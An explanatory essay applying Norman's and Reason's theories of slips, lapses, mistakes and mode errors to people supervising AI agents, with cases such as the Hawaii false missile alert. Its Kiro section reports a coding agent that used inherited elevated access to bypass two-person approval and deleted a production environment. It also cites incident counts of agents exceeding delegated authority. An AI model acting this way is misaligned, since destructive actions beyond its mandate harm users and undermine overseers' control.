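# Slips and mode errors by people who supervise autonomous agents

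## Supervising an agent, and what a slip is

A slip is an unintended action that comes from a sound intention. For example, someone means to put the lid back on the sugar bowl but puts it on the coffee cup. Psychologists were collecting slips of the tongue by the end of the nineteenth century but began studying slips of action much later. The American cognitive scientist Donald Norman and the British psychologist James Reason developed two of the most influential accounts in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of their examples were domestic, but both soon applied their accounts to cockpits and nuclear plants.

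People who supervise autonomous agents make the same errors. An agent here is a system that takes many steps toward a goal without a command for each one. Examples are an autopilot and a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, usually called an "AI agent". The supervisor instructs the agent, watches it, approves some of its actions and can stop it. Supervisors act less often than people who do the work by hand, but one command may set off hundreds of steps, so a small error in giving it can affect many of them before anyone checks.

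### The supervisor's cycle

Engineers were studying this kind of work decades before language models existed. Nine specialists met for two days in February 1983 under the US National Research Council, and Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out the results in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. They define supervisory control as a person starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. The term comes from an analogy with managing people, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary.

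Sheridan and Hennessy describe a supervisor who plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. These steps repeat at different speeds. Small adjustments are continuous during monitoring, returning from intervening to instructing takes longer, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. In larger systems one supervisor may serve many automatic controllers and, they note, cannot be aware of everything happening in them. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, likened the pilots and plant operators of the time to managers. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, was gloomier and called operators "increasingly remote from the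 processes that they nominally govern".

A person who supervises an AI agent goes through much the same cycle, with some steps that Sheridan and Hennessy did not list. The supervisor decides beforehand what the agent may do without asking, approves or refuses other actions one at a time, and has to hand control back after stepping in. The day-to-day cycle is therefore to instruct, set permissions, watch, approve, intervene and hand back.

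For example, an engineer might supervise three coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software, in three similar windows. Agent A works on a test database of invented records that anyone may delete. Agent B works on the production database, which holds real customers' records. Agent C writes documentation. The engineer knows which agent is which, but at each step of the cycle she could still do something other than what she meant to do.

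| Step | What the engineer intends | What she does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Tell agent A to empty the customer table | Types the instruction into agent B's window |
| Setting permissions | Let agent B read the database without asking | Picks the next option in the menu, which also lets it make changes |
| Watching | Compare the number of rows in agent B's report with yesterday's | Sees the number she expects and misses the one on the screen |
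| Approving | Refuse any request that deletes data | Presses "approve" on a deletion, as she did for the twenty harmless requests before it |
| Intervening | Stop agent B | Stops agent A, while agent B carries on |
| Handing back | Undo her own temporary change, then restart agent B | Restarts agent B with the temporary change still in place |

Planning and learning are also part of the cycle, but the errors there are mostly errors of judgment. Watching can go wrong in execution. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) gives the example of train drivers who occasionally see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that spot. In a familiar task, Reason writes, people come to accept a crude match to what they expect.

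Norman and his colleagues watched people use an office photocopier that ran only after the user inserted a plastic budget card. People frequently walked off without the card. They had their copies, and they didn't need to take the card out to get anything else they wanted from the machine. An engineer who has just got agent B running again is in the same position, with the result they wanted and nothing further to gain from handing back.

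### Slip, lapse, mistake and violation

Reason defines error broadly, as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal "without the intervention of some chance agency" (quoted in *Error Messages*, Darby's 2014 review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*). A pedestrian struck by falling space debris does not reach the other side of the street, but has made no error. A golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has reached the goal by chance, but did not play the shot correctly.

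Reason sorts errors by asking whether the person meant to act, if so, whether the actions went as planned, and if they did, whether the plan achieved what the person wanted. The error is likely to be a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan failed.

Reason's interest in slips began with one of his own. In the early 1970s he was making tea when his cat started howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He knew how to do both tasks and had no mistaken belief about either. An engineer who types agent A's instruction into agent B's window makes the same kind of slip.

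A lapse happens when someone forgets to do something they intended to do. Reason's everyday example is a person who comes home to find the letter they meant to post still on the hall table. The engineer has a lapse if she means to tell agent C that a product has changed its name, takes a phone call, and forgets. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an American report on patient safety, distinguishes slips, which an onlooker could observe, such as turning the wrong knob, from lapses, which an onlooker could not, such as failing to recall something.

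In a mistake, people do exactly what they intended, but the intention was wrong, perhaps because of a bad plan or a bad assessment of the situation. *Reducing number entry errors* (2010), an article on keying in numbers, gives the example of someone who picks up the wrong receipts for an expense claim and enters every figure on them accurately. Similarly, an engineer supervising agent B might wrongly believe that last night's backup of the production database succeeded. She orders the agent to restructure the tables, and it does as she asked.

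A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. Reason (2008) stresses in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that most violations are not malevolent, because the person means to break the rule but not to cause harm. His example is the muddy track across a city park, where people ignore the architect's paths and walk straight from the bus stop to the underground. Some people break rules to save effort, some for the thrill of it, and others because the rules leave no workable way to finish the job. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together, yet some couplings were so short that a shunter could join them only when the buffers compressed. Similarly, suppose the engineer's company requires two people to approve every change to the production database, and one night she is the only one on shift. If she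 approves a change alone, knowing that this breaks the rule, she commits a violation.

One incident can involve several of these. In Reason's account of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the test's designers made mistakes, an operator slipped and let the reactor's power fall too low, and the operators then deliberately departed from safe procedure to complete the test.

The severity of an outcome is weak evidence of the kind of error that led to it. In the Institute of Medicine's example, a doctor chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg when she intended 1 mg. This is a slip, and it may kill the patient. Reason thinks that managers, journalists and lawyers habitually look for a monumental blunder behind every disaster, when the cause may have been ordinary absent-mindedness. The engineer's instruction clears out some invented records if it goes to agent A, but the same words may destroy a company's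 customer data if they go to agent B by mistake.

The classification matters because the remedies differ. Training helps prevent mistakes that come from ignorance. Incentives can reduce violations because people choose to commit them, although Reason prefers making the procedure worth following to increasing the penalty for ignoring it. Neither training nor incentives would do much for the engineer at the wrong window, because she already knew which database was which and had good reason to get it right.

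### How an intention becomes an action

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) gives the most detailed early explanation of why someone who knows the right thing to do, and wants to do it, might do something else. The theory is based on schemas, which are organised units of memory that can direct movement, such as knowing how to brake a car or how to drive home.

An action sequence begins with an intention, which Norman equates with the sequence's highest-level schema, or parent. Once active, the parent activates child schemas for the parts of the action, and each child can have children of its own, down to individual movements. A practised person needs to specify only the top level. The lower levels then complete the action largely by themselves, and the person needs to attend to it only at a few critical choice points.

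Many schemas are active at any moment, partly because one task has many parts and partly because people pursue several tasks at once, so something has to determine the order in which they run. Norman therefore gives every schema a set of trigger conditions as well as an activation value. An active schema runs only when the situation matches its conditions well enough, and a highly active schema can run on a poorer match than a weakly active one. Norman gives the direction of this trade-off but no formula, because he thought there was too little data to be more specific.

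His own example is the drive home from the university. He forms the intention to go home, and the schemas for steering, braking and following the route fire when needed while he talks to a passenger. One day he wants to stop at the fish store. The way there is almost identical to the way home, so the trip needs the usual schemas plus one new one, which must fire at a particular junction. If that schema is not active enough when he reaches the junction, he continues on the familiar route and arrives home without fish.

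The engineer's wrong-window error happens in much the same way. Her intention to reset the test data activates schemas for finding the window, clicking on the input line, typing the instruction and pressing Enter. Suppose the trigger for clicking is something like "a dark window with a blinking cursor". Agent B's window meets that condition as well as agent A's. If agent B's window is in front, she clicks there and types the instruction without making any further decision.

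*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) added an account of what attention does. In its model, a process called contention scheduling resolves most competition between schemas without deliberate attention. Deliberate attention can influence the outcome by making one schema more or less likely to win. People need it when an action is new, badly learned or dangerous, when they have to plan, and when they want to stop themselves from doing something habitual. An approval that departs from the usual pattern needs attention for the last reason, and a supervisor with three windows open may have little to spare.

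The evidence is weakest for loose matching, Norman's assumption that schemas can fire on an inexact match. He made the assumption because he could not otherwise explain many of the slips in his collection, so those slips cannot also serve as independent proof of it. He saw the need for laboratory tests and thought that errors of habit would be among the easiest to reproduce.

### Norman's three families of slip

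Norman uses the theory to group slips by the stage at which an action goes wrong. A slip can arise while the intention is forming, while schemas are becoming active, or when they are triggered.

Norman counts two kinds of error in forming an intention as slips: mode errors and description errors. He excludes bad goals and bad decisions, which also arise at that stage. In a mode error, the person misreads the situation and does something that would have suited a different one. The name comes from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, but people also make mode errors without computers. One of Reason's informants picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. (Norman's 1980 report treats errors in forming an intention as mistakes, which makes the mode error hard to classify.) In a description error, the intention is right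 but too loosely specified to single out one object. A man meant to throw a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, which was also an open container, though in another room. "The database window" is too loose a description when two windows fit it.

The largest group of slips comes from faulty activation. Sometimes a schema that has no part in the task becomes active and takes over. In a capture error, a strong habit takes over because it resembles the intended action. For example, a person who had recently been playing cards counted photocopied pages as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". Something in the surroundings can also activate the wrong schema. A man outside an office meant to phone the department secretary with its room number, but dialled the room number instead. Similarly, an engineer with a ticket number in front of her could easily type it where the number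 of rows belongs. An association in memory can have the same effect. A speaker who was picturing the Palomar observatory said "Lick", the name of an observatory near his old home.

The opposite problem is a schema that loses its activation too early. A person may then forget why he opened the refrigerator, or leave out a step, such as putting water in the coffee maker. People can also do steps in the wrong order or repeat them, like the person who began to pour a second kettle of boiling water into a full pot of fresh tea.

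In the remaining family of slips, the right schemas are active but are triggered at the wrong moment or not at all. A runner was counting his steps while preparing to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead. She said it first, and he answered "Thirty-three". In other cases, a person thinks of an action instead of doing it. A computer user made a typing error, thought of the character that would delete the line, and went on typing without entering it. A supervisor may compose "stop" in her head, glance at a message from another agent, and later be sure that she sent the "stop".

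Norman worked from roughly 1,000 recorded incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, which included only slips that the person who made them or an observer had written down immediately. The others came from Reason's publications, a book on pilot error, official accident reports and an older study of pilots' errors with controls and instruments. He declined to give percentages, arguing that any count would mislead because observers choose what to record and he had set out to sample every form of slip.

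Reason estimates that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of strong habit. He thinks omissions are the most common error of all, because an intended step can be lost at any stage from planning to final check. His 1990 paper cites studies of nuclear plants in which omissions were the largest single category of human problem. These figures are rough at best, because they depend on which errors people noticed and how someone later classified them, and the classes overlap. For example, Norman concedes that turning the key in a car whose engine is already running could be a repeated step or a mode error.

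### Levels of performance, and the price of practice

Norman's theory is chiefly about routine action. Reason placed slips in a wider scheme with three levels of performance, which he took from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, people run through habitual sequences with little conscious control and no sense that anything is wrong. At the rule-based level, they have noticed a problem and have a ready-made answer, such as a checklist. At the knowledge-based level, they have no ready-made answer and must work one out.

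Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level. In a mistake, which occurs at the rule-based or knowledge-based level, the person has recognised a problem but chosen the wrong solution. A rule-based mistake often involves applying a good rule to a situation it doesn't fit. In Reason's example, a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic assumes the child has flu and misses the meningitis.

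The engineer may work at all three levels in one morning. She approves agent C's edits to the documentation with little thought, which is skill-based work. Then agent B reports that the disk is full, and she follows her team's written procedure for full disks. Later, agent B reports a fault that nobody on the team has seen before, and she has to think. She is probably most alert in the last case, but slips occur in the first.

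Experience therefore gives little protection against slips. "Absent-mindedness is the penalty we pay for being skilled," Reason writes, because being skilled largely means not having to attend to what one is doing. He names three conditions that cause slips: a habitual task in familiar surroundings, attention that is elsewhere, and a change in the plan or the surroundings. The change is easy to overlook, but without it the habit would have produced the right action.

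In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. Reason recounts that the driver told the inquest the height of the vehicle had slipped his mind and he was not thinking of it as a double-decker. His driving would have been competent in a single-decker.

Norman went further in his 1980 report and suspected, counterintuitively, that more skilled people make more slips. *Reducing number entry errors* makes the more cautious point that skilled users pay less attention to results that ought to be routine, so their errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Interviews in *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* (2018) are consistent with this. The nurses described sixteen slips or lapses, five mistakes and one violation. A nurse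 with more than five years' experience gave a patient co-codamol, the drug he had been on since he arrived, although she had seen the new prescription for codeine. A newly qualified nurse, by contrast, made an error because nobody had properly explained to her how to space the doses. The sample is small and includes only errors that people remembered and were willing to talk about, so it cannot show that experts slip more often than beginners. It does suggest that practice changes the kind of error people make, and that supervisors with long experience can still make slips.

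Reason explains nearly all of this with one principle, under-specification. When something needed for the correct action is missing, such as attention, a memory or a clear view of the situation, the mind fills the gap with whatever is frequent and familiar in that setting. The guess is usually right, because a response becomes familiar by being right often.

### Where this leaves the engineer

At her three windows, the supervisor can make several kinds of error. A mode is a state of the system that determines what commands and displays mean, and she makes a mode error when she gives a command that suits one mode while the agent is in another. For example, she asks agent B to "tidy up the old tables", expecting a proposal, but agent B is in a mode where it acts at once. She makes an outdated-state error when her command suited the world as she last saw it, as when she approves the removal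 of an empty table that has filled up since she checked. She makes a wrong-target error when she applies the right action to the wrong object, because "the customer table" describes something in both databases. She makes a capture error when a strong habit takes over from an action that resembles it, as when she has approved forty requests and approves the next before reading it. Agent B's permission mode is the setting that decides which of its actions need her approval, and she has a lapse when she loosens it for a ten-minute repair and forgets to tighten it before going home.

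## Where a slip ends and a misjudgment begins

The person's intention separates a slip from a mistake, but onlookers can rarely see it. A useful test is to imagine telling the person, right after they acted, what they had just done. The error was a slip if they would have said "That is not what I meant to do", and a mistake if they would have stood by the action and regretted it only after learning something new.

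The engineer who empties the customer table from agent B's window would say she hadn't meant to do it as soon as a colleague pointed at the screen. But she would stand by her order to restructure the tables until she heard that last night's backup had failed. A lapse is much like a slip in this respect. If she were told that she had gone home without tightening agent B's permissions, she would say that she had meant to tighten them. Someone who commits a violation stands by the action, knowing that it breaks a rule.

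The test works only if the person hears about the action and not its consequences. Almost anyone would deny having meant to lose a company's data, whatever kind of error they had made. The description should therefore cover only what the command did and to which object.

What people say they intended is better evidence within a minute of the action than at an inquiry, because their memories change once they know how things turned out. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, review experiments in which people who knew the outcome of an event overestimated what they would have foreseen and misremembered what they had known beforehand. Warning people about this bias did not remove it.

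### Whether a mode error is a slip

Mode errors are the hardest errors to classify as slips or misjudgments. For example, when the engineer told agent B to "tidy up the old tables", she expected a proposal, but the agent deleted them immediately.

There is a good case for calling this a mistake. She typed the words she meant to type, to the agent she meant to address. By Reason's questions, her actions went as planned, but the plan failed because she was wrong about the agent. The error also resembles the missed meningitis in his flu example, where someone applied a sound rule to a situation it did not fit. Norman's 1980 classification also supports calling it a mistake.

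In his 1981 paper, however, Norman counted the mode error as a slip, a false classification of the situation rather than a bad decision. The man who shouted "Come in" at a ringing telephone had not weighed the evidence and decided that someone was at the door. The engineer probably made no decision about agent B's mode either. If someone had asked her beforehand which mode it was in, she might have checked and answered correctly.

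The result of the test depends on how the colleague describes her action. She would accept "You typed 'tidy up the old tables'" but disown "You told agent B to delete the old tables". The second description is better because a mode determines what a command means, and the agent received an order to delete.

From here on, a mode error counts as a slip if the person would say they did not intend the command's immediate effect. With this definition, an investigator does not have to establish whether the person held a false belief about the mode or never thought about it, which the person may not know either. This definition also directs investigators to the display and the command, where a change could help someone who already understands their work.

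The drawback of the convention is that it groups an absent-minded expert with a beginner who has never heard of the mode and needs to be taught about it. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists better mental models among its countermeasures to mode error, along with better feedback and designs that block an action until some condition is met. An investigator should therefore also record whether the person knew that the mode existed.

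### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent the live alert during a drill at a change of shift. His position resembled that of someone supervising an AI agent in one respect, because a single command set off an automatic system that acted on a huge scale. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that most broadcasters' equipment and the four national wireless carriers relayed the message within seconds, and that neither the broadcasters nor the carriers had discretion to question it.

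The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) attributed the false alarm to "human error" the same day. Governor David Ige told reporters that an "employee pushed the wrong button" (Fortune, *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say*, 2018). *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by the state's investigator (Oliveira, 2018), describes a drop-down menu in which "Test missile alert" sent a message inside the agency and "Missile alert" sent it to the public. The officer chose the second and clicked "yes" to confirm. The agency had practised the checklist 26 times. The official explanation was easy to believe because people slip when a routine is familiar and two labels are similar.

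Seventeen days after the alert, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telephone regulator, published a different account. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reported that the supervisor of the outgoing shift had started the drill by playing a recording over the telephone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "This is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack. In a written statement, the officer said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and had believed the threat was real.

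If the man who sent the public a live missile alert believed an attack was under way, he made a mistake and not a slip. If someone had told him right away that the alert was live, he would have said that he meant to send it. He later learned that there was no attack, which was new information about the world and not about what he had done.

The FCC was cautious about his account at first. Wiley said that because the officer had refused an interview, investigators could not fully judge whether he had sent the alert on purpose or had known about the drill and sent it by accident. Wiley noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "This is not a drill". Oliveira recorded the officer's claim without ruling on it, and found that everyone else in the room had clearly heard "exercise". By April the FCC had dropped its reservation, concluding in its final report that the employee "believed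 that the missile threat was real" (quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, 2018).

The officer told reporters that he had been "100 percent sure" at the time that the attack was real. He also said that a colleague had interrupted the loudspeaker message by picking up a telephone receiver, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *'Button pusher' feels 'pretty guilty, devastated' over false missile alert*. He had a reason to say this, since sincerely believing in an attack may sound better than clicking carelessly. But he had written his statement shortly after the incident, and colleagues told Oliveira that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. When a colleague told him to send the cancellation, he sat without responding until someone else took his mouse, which fits either account. On balance the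 evidence favours a mistake over a slip, though it depends heavily on his own word.

### The Kiro outage

The evidence is thinner for a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises from a public incident repository. AWS had assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally needed for changes to production systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for roughly thirteen hours.

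Amazon published a rebuttal after the *Financial Times* reported the outage. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual work. It also said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Press accounts put more weight on the agent's freedom. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions, and that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards.

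The "user error" here could have been a slip, if someone meant to give the role narrow permissions and selected broader ones; a lapse, if they forgot to remove permissions after an earlier job; or a misjudgment, if they granted the broad permissions on purpose, thinking them safe. To apply the test, an investigator would have to tell the person who configured the role, "You have just given it the power to delete this environment." Amazon's explanation does not include that person's answer, and the word "misconfigured" could describe any of these errors.

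The third possibility is that the agent overreached. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but objected that an AI agent made this one. The objection is a good one because broad permissions explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same access would still have had to decide that deletion was a sensible way to fix a bug. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* points out that Amazon sells subscriptions to Kiro, so the company also has a commercial interest in which explanation is accepted.

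The most likely explanation combines the two. Amazon admits an error in the access controls, and the agent then took a drastic step that those controls should have prevented. Whether the human error was a slip or a misjudgment is unknown. The remedy does not settle the question, because a second reviewer could catch a slip, a bad decision or an overreaching agent.

### When people do as they intend and still miss the defect

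The laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much clearer case of misjudgment. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

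Participants left the defect in place in 43 of the 71 tasks that had silent defects and usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look for problems.

Participants usually went wrong in choosing what to check. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants made only generic checks in 23 of the 71 tasks. In five they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

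Most of these participants deliberately ran those checks and handed over the code, but they misjudged what a passing check proved. One said of the test cases and the required check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". An engineer who presses "approve" out of habit before reading the request has made no such judgment.

Skill also made a difference, which one would expect with mistakes but not with slips, since experience gives little protection against slips. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but these percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They were no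 more likely to make additional checks in the second half, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

The overall failure rate is weak evidence about programming at work. The researchers planted the defects, and success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. One participant admitted checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. A few of the failures may have been slips. In the five cases where participants overlooked revealing evidence, some may have misunderstood the result, and others may have misread the number on the screen as the one they expected. The researchers' record of clicks and test runs doesn't show which happened.

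### The objection to "human error"

Some researchers doubt that sorting people's errors helps at all. Woods and colleagues open *Behind Human Error* with a parable about a man who operates a complex system. He must enter one number when the screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number for B, and the machine blows up instead of shutting down. Many people conclude that he made an error and that there is nothing more to know. Others blame the designers and managers, who say that they followed the rules of their profession and could not have known what would happen.

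Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" is a label people apply after the event, through a social and psychological process, to what was really a joint failure of people, machines and organisations. They do not consider it a well-defined category of performance. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who joined them as an author for the second edition of their book, is one of the best-known advocates of this view.

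Woods and Cook support the objection with research on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In one study, anaesthesiologists read descriptions of identical care and judged it more harshly when they believed the patient had come to harm. Woods and Cook also describe how investigations of military aircraft crashes in the 1940s blamed the pilots. Fitts and Jones then found that pilots often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of how designers had laid out the cockpit, and better layouts helped when blaming pilots had not.

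The false alert in Hawaii supports much of this. The agency blamed human error within hours and later fired the officer. Oliveira's investigation found that poor software design and weak management controls had also contributed. Wiley criticised the confirmation prompt, which read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" for both tests and live alerts. Firing the officer would not have changed that prompt for his replacement.

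The objection is right about causes. Calling the engineer's error a slip describes what she did in relation to what she meant to do, but doesn't explain why two dangerous windows looked the same. But the critics accept that there are different kinds of error, which is the first of the fourteen premises in *Behind Human Error*. Woods and Cook also think that researchers can often predict what kinds of error people will make with a given system, though they are very poor at predicting when or how many. Designers need that knowledge because a change that prevents one kind of error may do nothing about another.

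The proposals that followed the Hawaii alert show the difference between a slip and a misjudgment. The table compares their likely effects if the officer had known about the drill but clicked the wrong item with their likely effects if he had believed the attack was real.

| Change | If he meant to send the test | If he believed the attack was real |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that names the live missile alert | Would probably have stopped him | He would have confirmed it |
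| Separate screens for test and live alerts | Would probably have stopped him | He would have used the live screen |
| No "This is not a drill" in drill recordings | Little effect | Would have removed the words that misled him |
| Approval by a second officer | Would probably have stopped the alert | Would probably have stopped the alert, because his colleagues knew it was a drill |

The agency introduced a two-person rule on the day of the alert. That rule helps whether the officer chose the wrong menu option or mistook the drill for a real attack. If the agency had accepted the first explanation and changed only the menu, the next officer could still have heard a drill recording that announced a real attack.

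### Why AI incident records cannot supply a count

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest body of evidence that might seem to show how often supervisors of AI agents slip and how often they misjudge. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and kept 695 incidents after removing duplicates and screening the candidates against news reports and other sources.

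The researchers sorted the incidents into twelve types of failure in the interaction between people and agents. An incident could belong to several types. The most common was "boundary violation", with 261 incidents, in which an agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents, and their coding agreed well.

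None of the twelve types corresponds to a slip. Wang and colleagues based each one on "observable evidence from the source reports rather than inferred intentions or mental states". This was sensible, since a coder working from news stories would otherwise have had to guess what people intended. But intention is what separates a slip from a mistake, so the types can't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues use the Kiro outage as an example of "overextension of delegated authority", where permission for one purpose gradually extends to others. That description fits whether somebody selected the wrong role by accident or chose it on purpose.

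The selection of incidents is also a problem, because Wang and colleagues included only cases in which the agent had caused an actual failure or harm. If the engineer tells agent B to empty the customer table and it obeys perfectly, a coder could reasonably decide that the agent did not fail and exclude the case. Slips that people catch in time are even less likely to appear, because repositories depend largely on press coverage and organisations seldom publicise errors they have corrected. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens.

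The way repositories describe incidents adds to the difficulty of telling a slip from a misjudgment. The AI Incident Database lists *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) under an incident title that includes the tool, the service and the length of the outage, but not what the engineer was trying to do.

Wang and colleagues recommend that repositories also record how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. These additions would help explain many incidents, but counting slips would also require the supervisor's own account of what they had meant to do, recorded as promptly as the slips in Norman's collection.

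## Mode errors: the right command for the wrong mode

A remote control can cause mode errors. Andre and Degani, in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (1997), describe a remote that controls a television, a stereo, a cable box and a VCR. Someone presses "VCR" and starts a film. Later the telephone rings, and they rush to mute the sound. Pressing "mute" does nothing, because the remote is still in VCR mode and "mute" is a television command. The buttons look the same in every mode, so the user has to remember which device they chose last.

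### What makes a mode error

A supervisor makes a mode error when she gives a command that would have the immediate effect she wants if the machine were in the mode she takes it to be in, but has a different effect in the mode it is actually in. She may have a definite false belief about the mode, or she may assume a mode without thinking about it.

The definition also covers errors of omission if "do nothing" counts as a command. A machine left alone may do one thing in *m* and another in *m′*. If it is in *m* and its supervisor leaves it alone only because she thinks it is in *m′*, she has made a mode error.

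In "propose" mode, agent B lists changes and waits for approval, while in "act" mode it makes them immediately. The table lists the engineer's order to tidy up the old tables alongside four other cases.

| Agent B's mode | Mode the engineer assumes | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Act | Tells it to tidy up the old tables | It deletes them, as she intended |
| Act | Propose | Asks how many rows the customer table has | It gives the same answer in either mode |
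| Act | Propose | Gives no command while the agent is idle | Nothing happens, but her belief is still false |
| Act | Propose | Tells it to tidy up the old tables | It deletes them when she expected a list: a mode error |
| Act | Propose | Leaves a tidying job running that a colleague started | It deletes tables while she waits for a list: a mode error of omission |

A mode error requires a command whose effect depends on the mode, a false belief about the mode, and an action or omission based on that belief. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, call mode error a breakdown of the human-machine system because it happens only when the user loses track of the mode and the designer has made the same action do different things in different modes.

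In *The Humane Interface*, the interface designer Jef Raskin calls an interface modal with respect to a gesture, such as a key press, if the response to the gesture depends on the machine's current state and that state is not the user's "locus of attention", or what the user is attending to at that moment. By this definition, Caps Lock is a mode for a typist who has forgotten about it but not for one who is thinking about it.

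Raskin's definition suits supervision well in one respect, because a supervisor's attention is supposed to be elsewhere most of the time. Almost any state of a long-running agent that changes what her commands do will therefore become a mode when she turns to other work. But a person can attend to a mode without understanding it. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a definition of mode confusion that includes crews who know which mode they are in but not how the automation behaves in it. For example, Boeing researchers found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the flight plan.

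The definition based on belief is also easier to apply after an accident. Investigators can often work out which mode the crew's actions would have made sense in, but they can rarely establish what anyone was paying attention to.

### When the machine changes mode by itself

Early research on mode errors mostly concerned word processors and similar devices, which changed mode only when the user told them to. Sarter and Woods thought this research no longer described the errors people made with advanced automation. Their main example was the flight management system, a set of cockpit computers that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. It gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. According to a 2004 Boeing paper that Rosenkrans quotes, a typical airliner had about 25 modes for controlling its thrust, lateral path and vertical path.

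A pilot supervising such a system needs what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Knowing the current mode is only part of this, because the mode may change without a command.

Such indirect transitions can happen when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew programmed earlier, when the system switches modes to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition, or when a command meant for one purpose also changes the mode. In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737 was turning onto a new heading, with the automation set to follow it, when the plane flew through turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The system changed to a different steering mode and the plane turned past the heading. According to the captain's report, which Rosenkrans cites, neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller corrected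 them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

Delays make indirect transitions harder to catch. A word processor in the wrong mode usually shows the effect at the next keystroke. A flight management system can hold a wrong setting for a long time before the aircraft does anything unusual, and by then the pilot may not connect the aircraft's behavior to the setting.

More than one person may also be giving commands. If one pilot changes a setting while the other is talking to air traffic control, the second pilot's next input may have an effect that neither expects. The same could happen to the engineer if a colleague changes agent B's permission mode while she is at lunch.

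With a simple device, losing track of the mode does no harm until the user acts. An autonomous system keeps acting, so its supervisor can make a mode error just by failing to intervene.

The form of a display can make mode errors more likely. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots entered both rate and angle of descent in the same window. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost identical to an angle of 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check a separate indication to know what the number meant. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed in France after descending abnormally fast. According to the accident report, which Rosenkrans quotes, the crew gave an unintentional command because they believed a different vertical mode was selected.

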